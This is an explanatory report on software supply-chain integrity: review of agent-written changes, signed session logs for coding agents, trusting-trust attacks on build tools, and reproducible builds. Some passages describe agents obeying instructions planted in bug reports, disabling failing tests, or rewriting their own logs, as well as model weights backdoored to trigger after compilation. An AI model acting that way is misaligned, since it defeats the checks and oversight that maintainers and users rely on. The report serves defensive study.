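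Projects can narrow the gap somewhat. TODO Group (2026) describes a workflow that keeps the agent's standing instructions in a versioned file, so people can review changes to them as they would code. The workflow also requires a set number of approvals, which stops the agent from merging its own work. Neither measure controls what the agent reads during a task.

SLSA does not appear to have decided yet how its robot rule applies to agents. *Proposal*, a 2026 GitHub issue by the user razashariff, suggests levels running from Agent Level 0, for an agent of unknown origin, to Agent Level 3, for an agent whose code, tools, model and configuration all have Level 3 provenance. The issue is marked "Done", with no reason given. Even if SLSA had adopted the levels, they would show where an agent came from but not what it may approve. Notes from OpenSSF, the foundation whose working group houses SLSA,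 record no decision on agents up to 6 May 2026, although SLSA also holds its own specification meetings.

### What an approval is worth at high volume

Suppose an agent uploads 100 changes a day to logtrim from its own account. Level 4 then requires 200 human reviews, which at ten minutes each would take Mara and Jonas a combined total of about 33 hours a day. They can let changes pile up, grant the agent an exception, or approve changes they haven't really read.

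SLSA calls the last option "rubber stamping" and lists it as a threat "not currently addressed by SLSA", along with changes that look harmless but aren't. Level 4 therefore establishes that two people approved a change, but not that either of them understood it.

The SLSA specification discusses speed mainly as a scheduling problem. It notes that if a team tries to merge 60 changes an hour, the main branch changes about once a minute, so a reviewer's view of it is soon out of date. It suggests using a buffer branch to collect approved changes and merge them together. This gives reviewers a stable version to look at, but it doesn't give them more time to review the changes.

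SLSA also suggests concentrating on security-relevant properties and ignoring things like variable names. This would help with most of logtrim's C code, but it would save little time on release.yml, where nearly every line affects what the build downloads or what it may access. Reviewers also need technical knowledge that isn't in the file, as with the cache permissions in the TanStack attack.

An agent's speed also causes difficulty because approval has to cover the final version of a change. If Jonas asks for a correction and the agent uploads a new version thirty seconds later, the earlier approvals no longer suffice. This rule is sensible because it stops an attacker from getting a harmless version approved and then swapping in a harmful one. But an agent that responds to every comment with a new version can quickly exhaust a reviewer's patience.

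Tomas would like to know how many harmful changes a reviewer catches at a given workload. He can't learn this from approval records, because they don't contain the faults that everyone missed. To measure it, somebody would have to give reviewers some changes with known faults, without revealing which ones were faulty, and vary how many changes they had to read. SLSA based its argument for two-party review on its analysis of threats and offered no such measurement. Google has said that engineers approve its AI-written code, but that statement doesn't show how many harmful changes they catch.

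A second AI could do some of the reading. Koch accepts that a verifier starting with a fresh context can reduce confirmation bias, but argues that a review by a language model cannot establish organisational independence. An AI review may still find bugs that Mara and Jonas would miss, but it shouldn't replace the human approval that the record is supposed to show.

### Recording the agent's session

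A session log can show actions that don't appear in the diff. For example, the agent may have read a bug report containing a planted instruction, or tried to disable a failing test before choosing a different fix.

In October 2026 Kainan and Hershman proposed Agentic Process Evidence (APE), a format for preserving this information. While the agent works, a collector records the prompts, the model's written reasoning, its replies, and each tool call with its arguments and results. Each session gets its own log. One commit may have several logs, because agents can start other agents or work in parallel.

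The collector can't label the logs with the commit at the start, since the commit doesn't exist yet. Once it does, the collector computes the SHA-256 digest of each log and writes an in-toto statement about the commit, in the same kind of signed envelope as a build record. For a change to release.yml, a simplified version might look like this:

```
subject          mara/logtrim at git commit 77c1...9fe3
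predicateType    agentic process evidence, v0.1
predicate
  processType    code-development
  providers      name and version of the harness
  sessionsLogs   log 1, sha256 a04d...51b8
                 log 2, sha256 e92f...07c6
  owner          mara
  result         COMPLETED
```

The commit identifier ties the statement to the code, and the digests tie it to the logs. If somebody edits a log afterwards, its digest no longer matches. At a later checkpoint, such as before deployment, a program can look up the statement for a commit, check the signature, fetch the logs and check that their digests match. It should block the commit if any step fails or the statement is missing.

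GitHub counts a required check as satisfied if its status is "skipped", so the evidence check has to report a failure when it can't find the evidence. Kainan and Hershman prefer to write the evidence once a commit reaches the main branch, because developers often rewrite their local commits before then. A check before the merge may therefore have no final commit to look up, but a check before deployment would have one.

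### Who controls the collector

The signature comes from software that runs alongside the harness on the agent's side. Kainan and Hershman want to keep the signing key and the stored logs out of reach of any tool the agent can call. Otherwise the agent could rewrite its own history and get a valid signature on the result.

The paper is less consistent about where the recording happens. Early on, it places recording inside the agent's "blast radius", meaning the harness and everything in it that the agent can influence, but the discussion puts logging strictly outside. Either description can be right, depending on the setup. If a collector gets its events from the harness, its records are trustworthy only if the harness is. A proxy between the agent and its model and tools can record the traffic independently, but it misses anything that takes another route.

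The most serious gap in the scheme is that it can't detect incomplete evidence. A checkpoint can easily reject a commit that has no evidence at all. But suppose three sessions contributed to Mara's commit and the collector saw only two. The statement would list two logs, both digests would match, and the signature would verify, but nothing in the statement would reveal the third session. The paper acknowledges that its signatures don't rule out missing sessions or false entries.

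False entries are also a practical concern, because a collector that simply copied a transcript like some of those from the OpenAI incident would sign the spoofed tool calls too.

The format requires an accountable owner and the name and version of the harness. The model and the list of reviewers are optional, though they are among the fields people would want most. This weakens APE for what is probably its best use, looking back after something goes wrong. If a model or tool turns out to be compromised, a company could search its logs for that name and find the commits it affected, but the search would miss sessions whose logs omit the name.

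For automatic decisions, APE allows another model to read the logs and judge whether the agent followed company policy. Its verdict becomes a second signed statement. People would then review only the cases the judge flags. This reduces the reading but makes the outcome depend on the judge's accuracy, for which the paper reports no measurements.

The authors' employer, JFrog, sells tools for storing and governing software artifacts, so it has a commercial interest in the problem. JFrog's *The Secret Sauce of SLSA* promotes its approach as a way to cope with agents that generate thousands of artifacts. That interest doesn't make the proposal wrong, and the paper openly acknowledges what signatures can't do. But the paper describes a design and doesn't report on a working system, so there is no evidence yet of how often a collector would miss sessions or how much work the checks would save.

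### Could somebody repeat the agent's step?

If Jonas doubts a build, he can try to rerun it and see whether he gets the same file. If he tries to check the agent the same way, by giving the same model the same prompt, he will often get different code.

One cause of the variation is deliberate random selection. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the program running it usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. Jonas can remove this source of variation by fixing the random numbers or always taking the most probable token.

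The probabilities themselves can still vary, because computers round numbers and the result depends on the order of the additions. Imagine a machine that keeps only three digits:

```
(100 + 0.4) + 0.4   =  100 + 0.4  =  100
100 + (0.4 + 0.4)   =  100 + 0.8  =  101
```

A model service processes many customers' requests together in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the chips add numbers. The answer to Mara's prompt may therefore depend slightly on how busy the service is, though this usually makes no difference. But if the model gives `<` and `<=` almost the same probability, a rounding error can determine which one it outputs, and the code that follows may then differ too.

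Even rare rounding changes add up over a long session. If rounding changed one token in 10,000 on average, a 20,000-token session would have about a 14% chance (0.9999²⁰⁰⁰⁰) of coming out identical.

Engineers can fix the rounding problem with routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. Some programs for running models now offer this, called deterministic inference, though it usually makes them slower. With the same weights, software, hardware and settings, the same input then gives the same tokens.

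But an agent's session has many other inputs. Web pages change, tests take different amounts of time, and parallel agents finish in a different order. To repeat a session exactly, Jonas would have to feed the recorded tool results back to the model instead of running the tools again. An APE log can contain those results, but its format also seems to allow hashes instead, which would not be enough. He would also need the model. If its weights are private, only the provider can run the test, and only while it keeps that version.

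If he manages all this and gets exactly the same release.yml, he knows that this model produces this file from these inputs. That is good evidence that nobody doctored the log or added lines to the file afterwards, but it doesn't show whether the file is safe. If the agent weakened the release permissions because of an instruction in a bug report, it will get the same bug report in the repeat and weaken them again. If the model itself has a harmful tendency, the repeat would reproduce that too.

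According to Trail of Bits, compilers have determinism and semantic guarantees, and language models lack both. Deterministic inference supplies the first. Semantic guarantees are harder to provide, because a C program has a defined meaning that its binary is supposed to preserve, while a request to "make the release faster" can have many acceptable answers and a few dangerous ones, and Jonas can't tell which kind he got by comparing two runs.

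However, he can read the file. Source code is text, so Mara and Jonas can judge a change to release.yml without knowing how the agent arrived at it, much as they would judge a stranger's change. They judge what is written in the repository and don't see the programs that later turn it into a binary.

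## How can a build tool carry a change its source does not show?

The compiler that builds logtrim is a program that an earlier compiler translated. Its source shows what it should do, but its behavior depends on its binary, and so also on the binary that built it. An attacker who tampers with a compiler's binary can make a change that survives into later versions even though the source contains no trace of it. Programmers call this a trusting-trust attack, after the lecture that made it famous.

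### How a compiler passes on what it has learned

*Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) introduces the idea with a harmless example. C programmers write `\n` for a new line, and the compiler converts this into the number the computer uses. Since the C compiler is written in C, its source can contain a rule equivalent to "for `\n`, output `\n`". The rule works without stating the number because the compiler's existing binary already contains it.

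Suppose a programmer wants to add `\v`, which stands for a vertical tab and has the number 11. The existing binary rejects any source that uses `\v`, so the programmer has to write out the number once:

| Step | Rule in the compiler's source | What the new binary outputs for `\v` |
|---|---|---|
| Before | None | An error |
| Once | For `\v`, output 11 | 11 |
| Afterwards | For `\v`, output `\v` | 11 |

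After the last step the number 11 no longer appears in the source, but every compiler built from that source still outputs it.

An accidental mistake could persist in the same way. If the programmer had typed 12, the final source would look correct, but every later compiler would be wrong. Someone would soon notice a faulty tab, but a change that no test covers could last much longer.

### A compiler with two exceptions

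Thompson's attack does this on purpose. His tampered compiler translates almost everything correctly, with two exceptions:

| Clean source that the compiler receives | Binary that it produces |
|---|---|
| The Unix login program | A login program that also accepts the attacker's password |
| The compiler itself | A compiler with both of these exceptions |
| Anything else | A correct program |

The compiler exception copies the harmful login exception into each new build of the compiler. The attacker needs tampered source only once, to build the first bad binary, and can then restore the clean source. If Mara becomes suspicious and rebuilds the compiler from that source, she has to use the tampered compiler to do it, so the new one is tampered too.

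Mara could try to compare the binary with the source directly. Silva and Pereira (2025) point out in *Certified Compilation based on Gödel Numbers* that no general procedure can decide whether a binary means the same as an arbitrary source program. She may still be able to check one particular compiler, but she can't expect a program that checks them all.

### An idea from the Air Force

Thompson credited the idea to an Air Force document that he could no longer find. It was Karger and Schell's (1974) *Multics Security Evaluation Vulnerability Analysis*, which examined the security of Multics, an operating system that many people could use at once. The report discussed trap doors, which are hidden changes that let an intruder back into a system. An intruder could hide one well by changing only the binary, but recompiling the system from source would remove it.

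A trap door in the compiler would let an intruder's other trap doors survive recompilation. Most of the core of Multics was written in the programming language PL/1, so a tampered PL/1 compiler could reinsert them each time the system was recompiled. The compiler was also written in PL/1, so it could preserve its own trap door in the same way. Karger and Schell thought this would cost perhaps five times as much as their other attacks, or less than about $20,000 in total. They considered even several hundred times the cost of those attacks trivial for a foreign agent.

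Karger and Schell (2002) recount in *Thirty Years Later* that the Air Force's contract required the manufacturer, Honeywell, to deliver source code so that the Pentagon could recompile the system, a precaution that a compiler trap door defeats. They didn't build a compiler trap door, but they planted a harmless ordinary one at the development site, and Honeywell shipped it to the Pentagon. Their report hinted at it, yet nobody found it until about a year after publication. Thompson later built a self-copying compiler trap door into an early Unix. After his lecture, Karger and Schell sent him their report, and he corrected the citation in a reprint.

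The idea also influenced US government policy. The highest class of the government's security standard required new versions to be built from source with a compiler under strict configuration control. This control makes later tampering with the compiler harder, but it would also preserve any earlier tampering.

### Tampered tools in real attacks

The virus Induc came fairly close to Thompson's design. It looked for Delphi, a set of programming tools, and replaced a file in Delphi's standard library, the ready-made code that goes into every program. Every program the developer then compiled carried the virus, even though the developer's own source was clean, and could infect the next Delphi user who ran it.

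According to Securelist's *A short history of Induc*, the virus spread for about a year before a Russian programmer, Aleksandr Alekseev, identified it in August 2009. It did nothing except copy itself, so antivirus programs had little to detect. Graham Cluley's *W32/Induc-A virus being spread by Delphi software houses* reports that the security company Sophos then received more than 3,000 different infected samples in about a day. Some of the infected programs were on antivirus companies' lists of safe software. Others were criminals' tools for stealing bank details, so their makers' computers had evidently been infected too.

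One infected program, the messaging client QIP, checked itself against a stored checksum whenever it started. The virus had got in during compilation, before QIP's makers computed the checksum, so the infected program passed. When antivirus software removed the virus, QIP failed the check and no longer worked properly. A digest in a provenance record likewise can't reveal a change made before the digest was computed.

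Securelist doubted that criminals would adopt Induc's method, because they had plenty of simpler ones. But in *Win32/Induc.C*, Lipovský (2011) described a new version that downloaded other malware, including a password stealer. He also noted that the original virus appeared to be influenced by Thompson's lecture.

The 2015 malware XcodeGhost was simpler and reached far more people. Xcode, Apple's official tool for making iPhone apps, was a download of nearly 3 gigabytes, and Apple's servers could be very slow from China, so some developers took copies from a file-sharing service, where somebody had uploaded tampered ones. Palo Alto Networks' *Novel Malware XcodeGhost Modifies Xcode, Infects Apple iOS Apps* found that the tampered tool added code to the developers' apps without their knowledge, and that at least two of those apps had passed Apple's review. Vice's *The Fortnite Trial Is Exposing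 Details About the Biggest iPhone Hack* quotes an Apple email, later revealed in court documents, that puts the scale at 128 million customers and more than 2,500 apps. The added code collected information about the device, and Apple said it had no evidence of any malicious use.

An ordinary signature check would have stopped XcodeGhost. When Palo Alto Networks checked Apple's signature on the tampered copies, it found the extra files. The malware also didn't copy itself into later versions of Xcode, so a developer could remove it by installing a genuine copy.

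Tripwire reports, citing the security company Kaspersky, that in a 2019 case attackers tampered with a Microsoft linker, the tool that joins compiled pieces into one program, and that the linker then put malware into video games. Kaspersky's *ShadowHammer* adds that the infected programs had the affected companies' digital signatures, so checking those signatures would not have revealed the malware.

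CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT* describes how the SolarWinds intruder's program waited for a build to start and swapped one source file during the build, leaving the compiler unchanged. The program included safeguards against breaking the build, because a failed build might have alerted the developers. It had to be present on the build machine for every build, whereas a trusting-trust attack requires the attacker to act only once.

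### One replaced program in NixOS

Well-documented examples of the full attack are rare. In July 2026, Malka, Sharma and colleagues demonstrated one in *Trusting-Trust Attack against an Entire Linux Distribution through Binary Manipulation* without modifying a compiler. They used strip, a small utility that removes information a finished program doesn't need in order to run, such as names that help with debugging. Strip never reads source code.

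They targeted NixOS, a Linux-based operating system. Building NixOS from source requires a compiler and other tools, so the version they tested started from a bootstrap seed of roughly twenty ready-made programs. The build uses these to make new copies of the tools from source, then uses the new copies to make further ones. The final set of tools no longer refers to the seed.

The researchers assumed that an attacker could replace one program in the seed but couldn't change any source code or build instructions. An attacker might replace the program by breaking into the system that produces the seed, making an authorised update to it, or persuading the maintainers to accept a new one.

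A tool can carry the attack if it meets three conditions:

1. The build relies on a ready-made copy of the tool before building the tool from source.
2. An older copy of the tool modifies the newly built copy.
3. The new copy does the same job in later builds.

NixOS runs strip on nearly every program near the end of its build, including each new copy of strip, so a tampered copy can pass the change to the next one. Malka and colleagues looked at close to forty other tools and found that patchelf, which adjusts finished programs so they can find their libraries, also meets all three conditions. Tools that copy programs into place are plausible carriers too, unlike tools that unpack archives or edit source text, which don't normally rewrite finished programs.

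The researchers built the complete graphical installer for NixOS with the tampered strip in the seed. Of the 3,799 programs in it that a user can start, 3,791 run from the command line. When the researchers ran these, all but one displayed the harmless message that stood in for an attack. The exception was the web browser Firefox, which strip never processed because Firefox's build instructions turn it off.

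No package failed to build, and all the functional tests, which imitate a person installing the system and using graphical applications, passed. Such tests check whether programs do their job, so they did not detect that these programs also did something extra.

In some ways strip is a better carrier than a compiler. It reached programs from C, Python, Rust, Go and Lua projects, while a C compiler affects only the programs it compiles. Source changes also don't affect an attack carried by strip, whereas Thompson's compiler has to recognise its own source, so a large enough rewrite could end the attack without anyone noticing that it had existed.

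The experiment covered one run of the NixOS build on one type of processor. It didn't test whether the change would last through years of new releases, and other Linux distributions may not use strip in the same way. The researchers also made their version easy to spot. A real attacker could leave most programs alone and wait for a particular target, and that attack would be much harder to detect.

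### Accurate records of tampered programs

Suppose a build platform uses these tools to build logtrim, and issues a provenance record at every step. With some stages left out, the chain looks like this:

| Artifact | Source | Copy of strip that processed it | Is the record accurate? | Is the artifact tampered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First new strip | Official source | The one in the seed | Yes | Yes |
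| Final strip | Official source | The first new one | Yes | Yes |
| logtrim 2.4 | Mara's commit | The final one | Yes | Yes |

Each record lists the correct source, build instructions and builder, and the correct digest of the output file. The platform followed its instructions without interference. Level 3 isolation wouldn't help, because the fault is in a tool the build is supposed to use. Even a record that listed every tool would only give the correct digest of the tampered `strip` program.

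An independent party who repeats the build from the same seed gets the same tampered file. Malka and colleagues argue that comparing two compilers would also miss the change, although this depends on whether the second set of tools includes a different strip program.

Once somebody had identified the bad seed, accurate records would still help people trace every artifact that descends from it. But the record for logtrim may not list strip, and the final tools contain no reference to the seed. An investigator would need a complete set of build records for the tools themselves, which SLSA doesn't require.

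### How much does the experiment prove?

Thompson said he could have used an assembler, a loader or even a processor's microcode instead of a compiler to carry such an attack, and Karger and Schell had mentioned assemblers in a footnote ten years earlier. Malka and colleagues present their result as a correction to the common belief that only compilers can carry it. The principle is old, but they add a working example in a real operating system and a count of the programs it reached.

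A more serious objection is that the experiment begins with a tampered binary inside the build, so it isn't surprising that tampered programs come out. The figure of 3,790 shows how far the change spreads, and the test results show how little anyone would notice, but neither measures how likely an attacker is to get a program into the seed. A seed small enough for people to inspect would make such an attack much harder.

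Ordinary malware on a build machine that stays in use can also infect everything built there, without self-copying tools. A platform that starts each build on a fresh machine removes such malware, but it would install the tampered strip again every time.

### Models that change when compiled

AI models go through a similar step. A file of model weights can't run by itself, and companies often use a model compiler to turn the model's calculations into faster code for a particular chip. Researchers have shown two ways that compiling can change a model's behaviour without changing the weights file or any signature on it.

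In one, the compiler recognises what kind of model it is processing and adds a hidden behaviour that a suitable input triggers. *ML models must also think about trusting trust*, a Light Blue Touchpaper post by security researchers at Cambridge, describes this case and explicitly builds on Thompson's lecture. The compiler leaves the weights unaltered, so a complete record of the model's training wouldn't reveal the problem.

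In the other, the attacker leaves the compiler untouched and prepares the weights before publishing them. Compiling a model causes the same kind of tiny rounding differences that can make two runs of an agent diverge. In *Trusted Weights, Treacherous Optimizations*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) showed that an attacker can make these differences determine the model's answer. Their models behaved normally until they were compiled, after which the attack succeeded about 90% of the time on average. Accuracy on ordinary inputs hardly changed. They tested four open models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, so it is still unclear how well the attack works on the much larger models most people use.

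In both cases, a safety test of the uncompiled model is weak evidence about the safety of the version that users get. The sensible precaution is to test the compiled version and give it its own provenance record that lists the compiler and its settings. This can be difficult because the model is often compiled on the machine that will run it, after the last provenance check.

### What changes when agents maintain the tools

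No public case shows an AI agent planting a self-copying change in a build tool or tampering with a model compiler. The NixOS experiment did not involve an AI agent. Published accounts of the July 2026 OpenAI incident don't describe tampering with compilers or bootstrap seeds.

The NixOS result assumes that somebody can replace a program in the seed, and agents affect who can do that. An outsider has to break in or deceive the maintainers, but an agent that prepares new seeds would already have the access, and so would anyone who could manipulate it through a planted instruction. Review by two people helps less here than with source code, because a new seed may appear in the repository as little more than a new download address and digest. Mara and Jonas can't tell from a digest whether one of the programs in the seed is bad.

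An agent could also let in a tampered tool unintentionally. The developers who installed XcodeGhost were trying to avoid a slow download. An agent told to speed up logtrim's builds might likewise download the compiler from a faster mirror. Unless release.yml checks the compiler's signature or digest, nothing would stop the build from using a tampered copy.

Lack of skill used to be another obstacle. Karger and Schell noted that a compiler trap door requires detailed knowledge of the compiler's design, and capable coding agents presumably make that knowledge easier to acquire. But an agent that can already change logtrim's source or its release file has much simpler ways to cause harm. Tampering with a tool is attractive mainly where people check the source carefully but trust the binaries.

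Session logs could help trace such a change, but only if they cover the session in which the agent prepared the seed or built the first bad binary. The agent would need to tamper only once, and every later session could be clean, including the one in which an agent rebuilds the compiler from clean source. A company would therefore have to keep its logs for as long as it used any tool descended from that build.

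## What does an independent rebuild prove?

Suppose somebody rebuilds logtrim 2.4 from the same commit, on a machine with no connection to Mara's build platform, and gets exactly the file that Tomas downloaded. Tomas can then be fairly sure that no intruder on the platform changed the file. The match has to be exact because changing a single bit can make a safe program insecure, as Drexel, Hänggi and Méndez Veiga point out in *Reproducible Builds and Insights from an Independent Verifier for Arch Linux* (2025).

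### Reproducible and reproduced

The Reproducible Builds project has coordinated much of the work on such comparisons since 2015. Under its *Definitions*, a build is reproducible if any party with the same source code, build environment and build instructions can recreate the specified artifacts bit for bit. The environment usually includes tool and library versions, build settings, and details such as the machine's language setting. Build logs and other by-products don't normally have to match.

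Whoever publishes the software decides which of these details count. Mara could declare that logtrim is reproducible only in a folder named /build and with one specific compiler binary. This would satisfy the definition, although the project recommends keeping the list of conditions short.

A build can be reproducible even if nobody has reproduced it. SLSA uses "verified reproducible" for builds that two or more independent platforms have corroborated. If an intruder controls Mara's platform and she builds logtrim there twice, she may well get the same tampered file both times. Two clean builds elsewhere won't expose the intruder either, unless somebody compares them with the file on the registry. Reproducible Builds (2026) describes this comparison as the only way the technique can reveal a compromised build system.

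The Debian project, which produces a Linux-based operating system with tens of thousands of packages, runs both kinds of test. One service builds each package under deliberately varied conditions to find out what could change the result. Another, reproduce.debian.net, tries to recreate the files that Debian ships. In a message to developers, Gevers (2026), a member of Debian's release team, acknowledged that some people call the second test the "easy" one, but argued that it is the one that matters to users.

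### Why two honest builds differ

Most mismatches have dull causes:

| Cause | How it could affect logtrim | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Timestamps | The manual page includes the date of the build | Use a fixed date |
| Paths | The compiler stores the folder name /home/mara in the binary | Store relative paths, or always build in the same folder |
| Locale | One machine sorts a list by Swedish rules, another by English ones | Fix the language and region settings |
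| Ordering | The packaging tool adds files in whatever order the disk lists them | Sort the files first |
| Randomness | A tool adds a random identifier | Compute the identifier from the file's contents |

Drexel and colleagues counted 422 documented issues in November 2023, of which 30% involved timestamps, 17% randomness and 16% paths. Many tools now support SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH, a setting that replaces the current time with a date the publisher chooses. Mara would probably use the date of her last commit.

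Early projects controlled the build environment instead. Bitcoin Core became reproducible in 2011 so that users could check that nobody had altered the program to steal their bitcoins, and the Tor Browser followed two years later. Both used small, precisely defined virtual machines. Building this way removes accidental differences between machines, but it is slow and doesn't help with a tool that behaves randomly. Most projects now combine a controlled environment with repairs to the tools themselves.

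Some programs differ from one build to the next on purpose. Reproducible Builds (2026) reported in April that some programs written in Rust receive random bytes during the build, as a secret meant to protect them against a type of overload attack. These bytes make the build unreproducible but add little protection, because anyone who downloads the published binary can read them.

### Rebuilding logtrim

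An independent party that repeats builds and compares the results is a rebuilder. For logtrim the procedure would look like this:

1. During the original build, the platform records the exact version of every tool and library, along with the relevant settings.
2. The rebuilder fetches the source and the same versions of the tools, often from an archive of old packages.
3. It follows the build instructions in an isolated environment.
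4. It hashes its own file and compares the digest with that of the published one.
5. If the digests match, it signs an attestation. If they don't, somebody has to find out why.

The SLSA record for logtrim would not be enough for step 2 because it lists neither the compiler nor the compression library. Debian keeps this information in a separate .buildinfo file, which the Debian Wiki describes as a record of the build environment.

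For step 5, people mostly use diffoscope, which unpacks two files and displays their differences in readable form. If the only difference is a date in the manual page, Mara can fix it in an afternoon. Extra instructions in the compiled program need a much closer look. The display doesn't always include the cause of a difference. Gevers mentions Debian packages that differ visibly only in an identifier, while the real cause probably lies in separate debugging files that the service doesn't compare.

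Delay makes rebuilding harder. Reproducible Builds (2026) reported in July that Nanni, Malka and colleagues had tried to rebuild 18,904 versions of Android apps that the app store F-Droid had previously reproduced. They built 83% of them, and 94% of those were still identical, so about 78% passed overall. Missing dependencies caused most of the failures.

A passing result can also go out of date unnoticed. Arch Linux, another Linux-based system, listed its copy of the search tool grep as reproducible, but a user who repeated the build later got a different file. The build downloaded translations from a website, and these had presumably changed. Once a package matches, the usual rebuilding software doesn't test it again until a new version appears.

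### How much software passes?

On 9 May 2026, Debian began to enforce reproducibility, according to its *bits from the release team*. Its software now blocks a new package from "testing", the collection that will become the next release, if reproduce.debian.net can't recreate it. It also blocks an update to an existing package if the package was reproducible before and no longer is.

It's FOSS's *In a Big Move to Linux Security, Debian Makes Reproducible Builds Mandatory* gives the state of the next release, named forky, at the time. Of its architecture-independent packages, 98.29% passed, or 23,731 against 414. These packages contain things like scripts and documentation that are the same for every type of processor. Logtrim is a compiled C program and would not be among them, so the figures for specific processors are more relevant to it. Levsen (2026), in *reproduce.debian.net*, gave several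 in a talk on the day the rule took effect:

| Debian collection | Type of package | Share reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| forky, the next release | For ordinary PCs (amd64) | 97.2% |
| forky | For 64-bit ARM processors | 97.7% |
| trixie, the current release | For ordinary PCs | 95.6% |
| Security updates for trixie | For ordinary PCs | 82.7% |

The low figure for security updates comes from only 15 failing source packages, but a user who accepted only reproduced packages would have to make exceptions for some of the most urgent updates.

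The headline's "mandatory" is a little strong. Levsen explains that unreproducible packages already in testing can stay for now, and that the release team can grant exceptions or ignore results for some processors. Still, the rule gives maintainers of new packages a reason to make them reproducible before release. Previously, volunteers looked for unreproducible packages and sent in fixes.

Newer results are similar. An undated Reproducible Builds page on Debian's stress test, available in June, lists 36,485 forky packages for ordinary PCs (95.4%) as reproducible and 1,256 as producing differing files. Reproducible Builds (2026) also reported in June that every package in a basic container image of Debian's development version had passed.

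At Arch Linux, the share of packages that rebuilt identically rose from 75.8% in November 2023, according to Drexel and colleagues, to 86.3% in about March 2025. The later figure comes from a copy of Arch Linux's *Reproducible status* page, which lists 12,716 good packages and 2,026 bad ones. The bad packages include those that failed to build as well as those that came out different.

NixOS describes its build environments very precisely, but this doesn't guarantee identical results. Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann (2026), in *A Decade of Software Reproducibility in the Nix Package Ecosystem*, found that only 35% of NixOS packages from 2015 were bitwise reproducible, compared with up to 93% from 2024. The environment alone evidently didn't produce this improvement. In February 2025, NixOS counted 2,551 reproducible components out of 2,641 for its smallest installer. It warns that a few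 matching builds can't guarantee that a package will always match, since a rare circumstance may still change the result.

Outside these distributions the figures are far lower. Dietrich, Sun and colleagues studied 12,180 popular Python releases on PyPI and found that two automatic rebuilding tools matched only 15.4% and 19.1% of the published files. Solarin studied 2,000 GitHub projects with instructions for building a container image, which packages a program with everything it needs to run. Reproducible Builds (2026) reported in February that 56% of the projects still produced an image, and only 2.7% of those were reproducible without further adjustments.

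These rates determine how useful a mismatch is. If 2% of packages fail, people can investigate each failure, including any caused by tampering. If 85% fail, nobody will treat a mismatch as a warning.

Ignoring harmless differences lets more rebuilds match. Dietrich and colleagues wrote a program that reduces both packages to a common form before comparing them. It established equivalence for 60.2% of one tool's rebuilds from equivalent source and 78.9% of the other's. Malka and colleagues reply, in effect, that the results at NixOS show a looser standard may be unnecessary, though it seems worth having for PyPI today. But the comparing program then becomes part of the trusted base, because a rule that ignores too much could also hide a malicious change. Comparing digests avoids this risk.

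### Who runs the rebuilders

Most rebuilders for Linux distributions run the same program, rebuilderd, written by a developer known as kpcyrd. Levsen counts about five installations for Arch Linux, five or six for Debian and one for Fedora. He asked his audience to set up more so that users wouldn't have to trust him alone.

An independent rebuild doesn't take much equipment. Drexel and colleagues, at a university in Lucerne, rebuilt Arch Linux packages on a refurbished PC with 16 gigabytes of memory, although the largest packages need at least twice that. They also found a previously unnoticed packaging fault in 16 packages related to Certbot, which obtains security certificates for websites.

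NixOS is trying to spread the work of rebuilding across its users. *Lila* (Malka and Engelen, 2026) describes a system in which each participant's computer signs the digests of whatever it builds and sends them to a shared database. The trial version had collected more than 150,000 of these reports. A central server still gathers and distributes them, so it could selectively withhold reports, though it could not forge a participant's signature.

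Tomas can also require rebuilders to agree before he installs anything. *repro-threshold v0.1.0 released* (kpcyrd, November 2025) announced a tool that lets Debian users choose their rebuilders and set a minimum number that must have reproduced each package. If Tomas chooses three and requires two, an attacker who controls Debian's build server must also control or deceive two of his rebuilders. He can still install updates when one of the three is offline.

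The rule counts only confirmations, so the installation goes ahead if two rebuilders match the published file and a third produces a different one. The third file may differ because of a timestamp, or because its rebuilder was the only one the attacker didn't compromise, and the tool can't tell which.

docs.rs' *repro-threshold 0.1.0* calls the tool "very experimental". It assumes that too few of the chosen rebuilders will collude to reach the threshold, and the rebuilders can see which packages a user is interested in. There is also a list of packages that the tool will "blindly trust" because nobody can reproduce them yet. When kpcyrd announced the tool, the example was the Linux kernel, the part of the system that controls everything else. A user who exempts the kernel gives up the check where a hidden change could do the most damage.

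### SolarWinds and xz

The SolarWinds intruder swapped a source file during the build, so a rebuild on a clean machine would have produced different output. The mismatch would have been a clear warning only if the build was already reproducible, since otherwise SolarWinds would have expected differences. Outsiders couldn't have run this check because the source was private. SLSA notes that a company in this position would have to show its code to several independent rebuilders or develop several of its own, and considers this likely to be prohibitively expensive.

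Likewise, in the TanStack attack, rebuilding the listed commit without the tampered cache would have produced clean packages that didn't match the published ones, if TanStack's build was reproducible.

*How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor* (Malka, 2025) describes an attack on xz, a compression program that Linux distributions use to unpack source code. A maintainer using the name Jia Tan spent three years preparing a backdoor that let an attacker run commands on affected machines that had the remote-login program ssh installed. Andres Freund, a database developer, discovered it in March 2024 through diligence and perhaps luck.

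Part of the malicious material was only in the release archive, the bundle of source files that xz's maintainers published for each version. Such archives often contain many generated files that aren't in the git repository. *Verified Reproducible Tarballs* (2025) identifies poor checking of the differences between archive and repository as one factor in the attack. Anyone who rebuilt xz from the malicious archive would have reproduced the backdoor exactly.

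Malka nevertheless argues that reproducible builds could have caught it. *How NixOS could have detected the XZ supply-chain attack* (2025) proposes building xz a second time from an independently obtained archive and checking whether the results match. This check keeps the tools the same and varies the source. If the maintainers' archive and a copy taken from git produce the same binary, the extra files had no effect on it. If the binaries differ, someone should find out why. This would be a good check for many packages, but it works only while the two sources differ. Jia Tan was a maintainer and could have put all the malicious code in the git repository. The two builds would then have matched, though a reviewer might have noticed the code.

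For logtrim, the rebuilder can start from the commit in the provenance record. Many packages have no such record, and finding the right commit afterwards can be difficult. Li, Jiang and colleagues tested this on 2,984 Python packages, as Reproducible Builds reported in July. Version tags seemed to work for 85% of them, but auditors would have had to examine more than 10 million commits for the other 15%. Their method, which compares file contents, reduced that number to under 65,000.

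### Faults that every rebuilder copies

To get the same bytes, a rebuilder installs the same tools as the original platform. If one of those tools was tampered with, as strip was in the NixOS experiment, the rebuilder installs the tampered version too. Drexel and colleagues warn that independent rebuilders who use the same compromised compiler can produce malicious files that are completely reproducible.

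| Where the fault is | Would a rebuild of logtrim differ? |
|---|---|
| An intruder on the original build machine | Yes |
| A tampered file in the original platform's cache | Yes |
| A binary that someone replaced after the build | Yes |
| Malicious code in Mara's commit | No |
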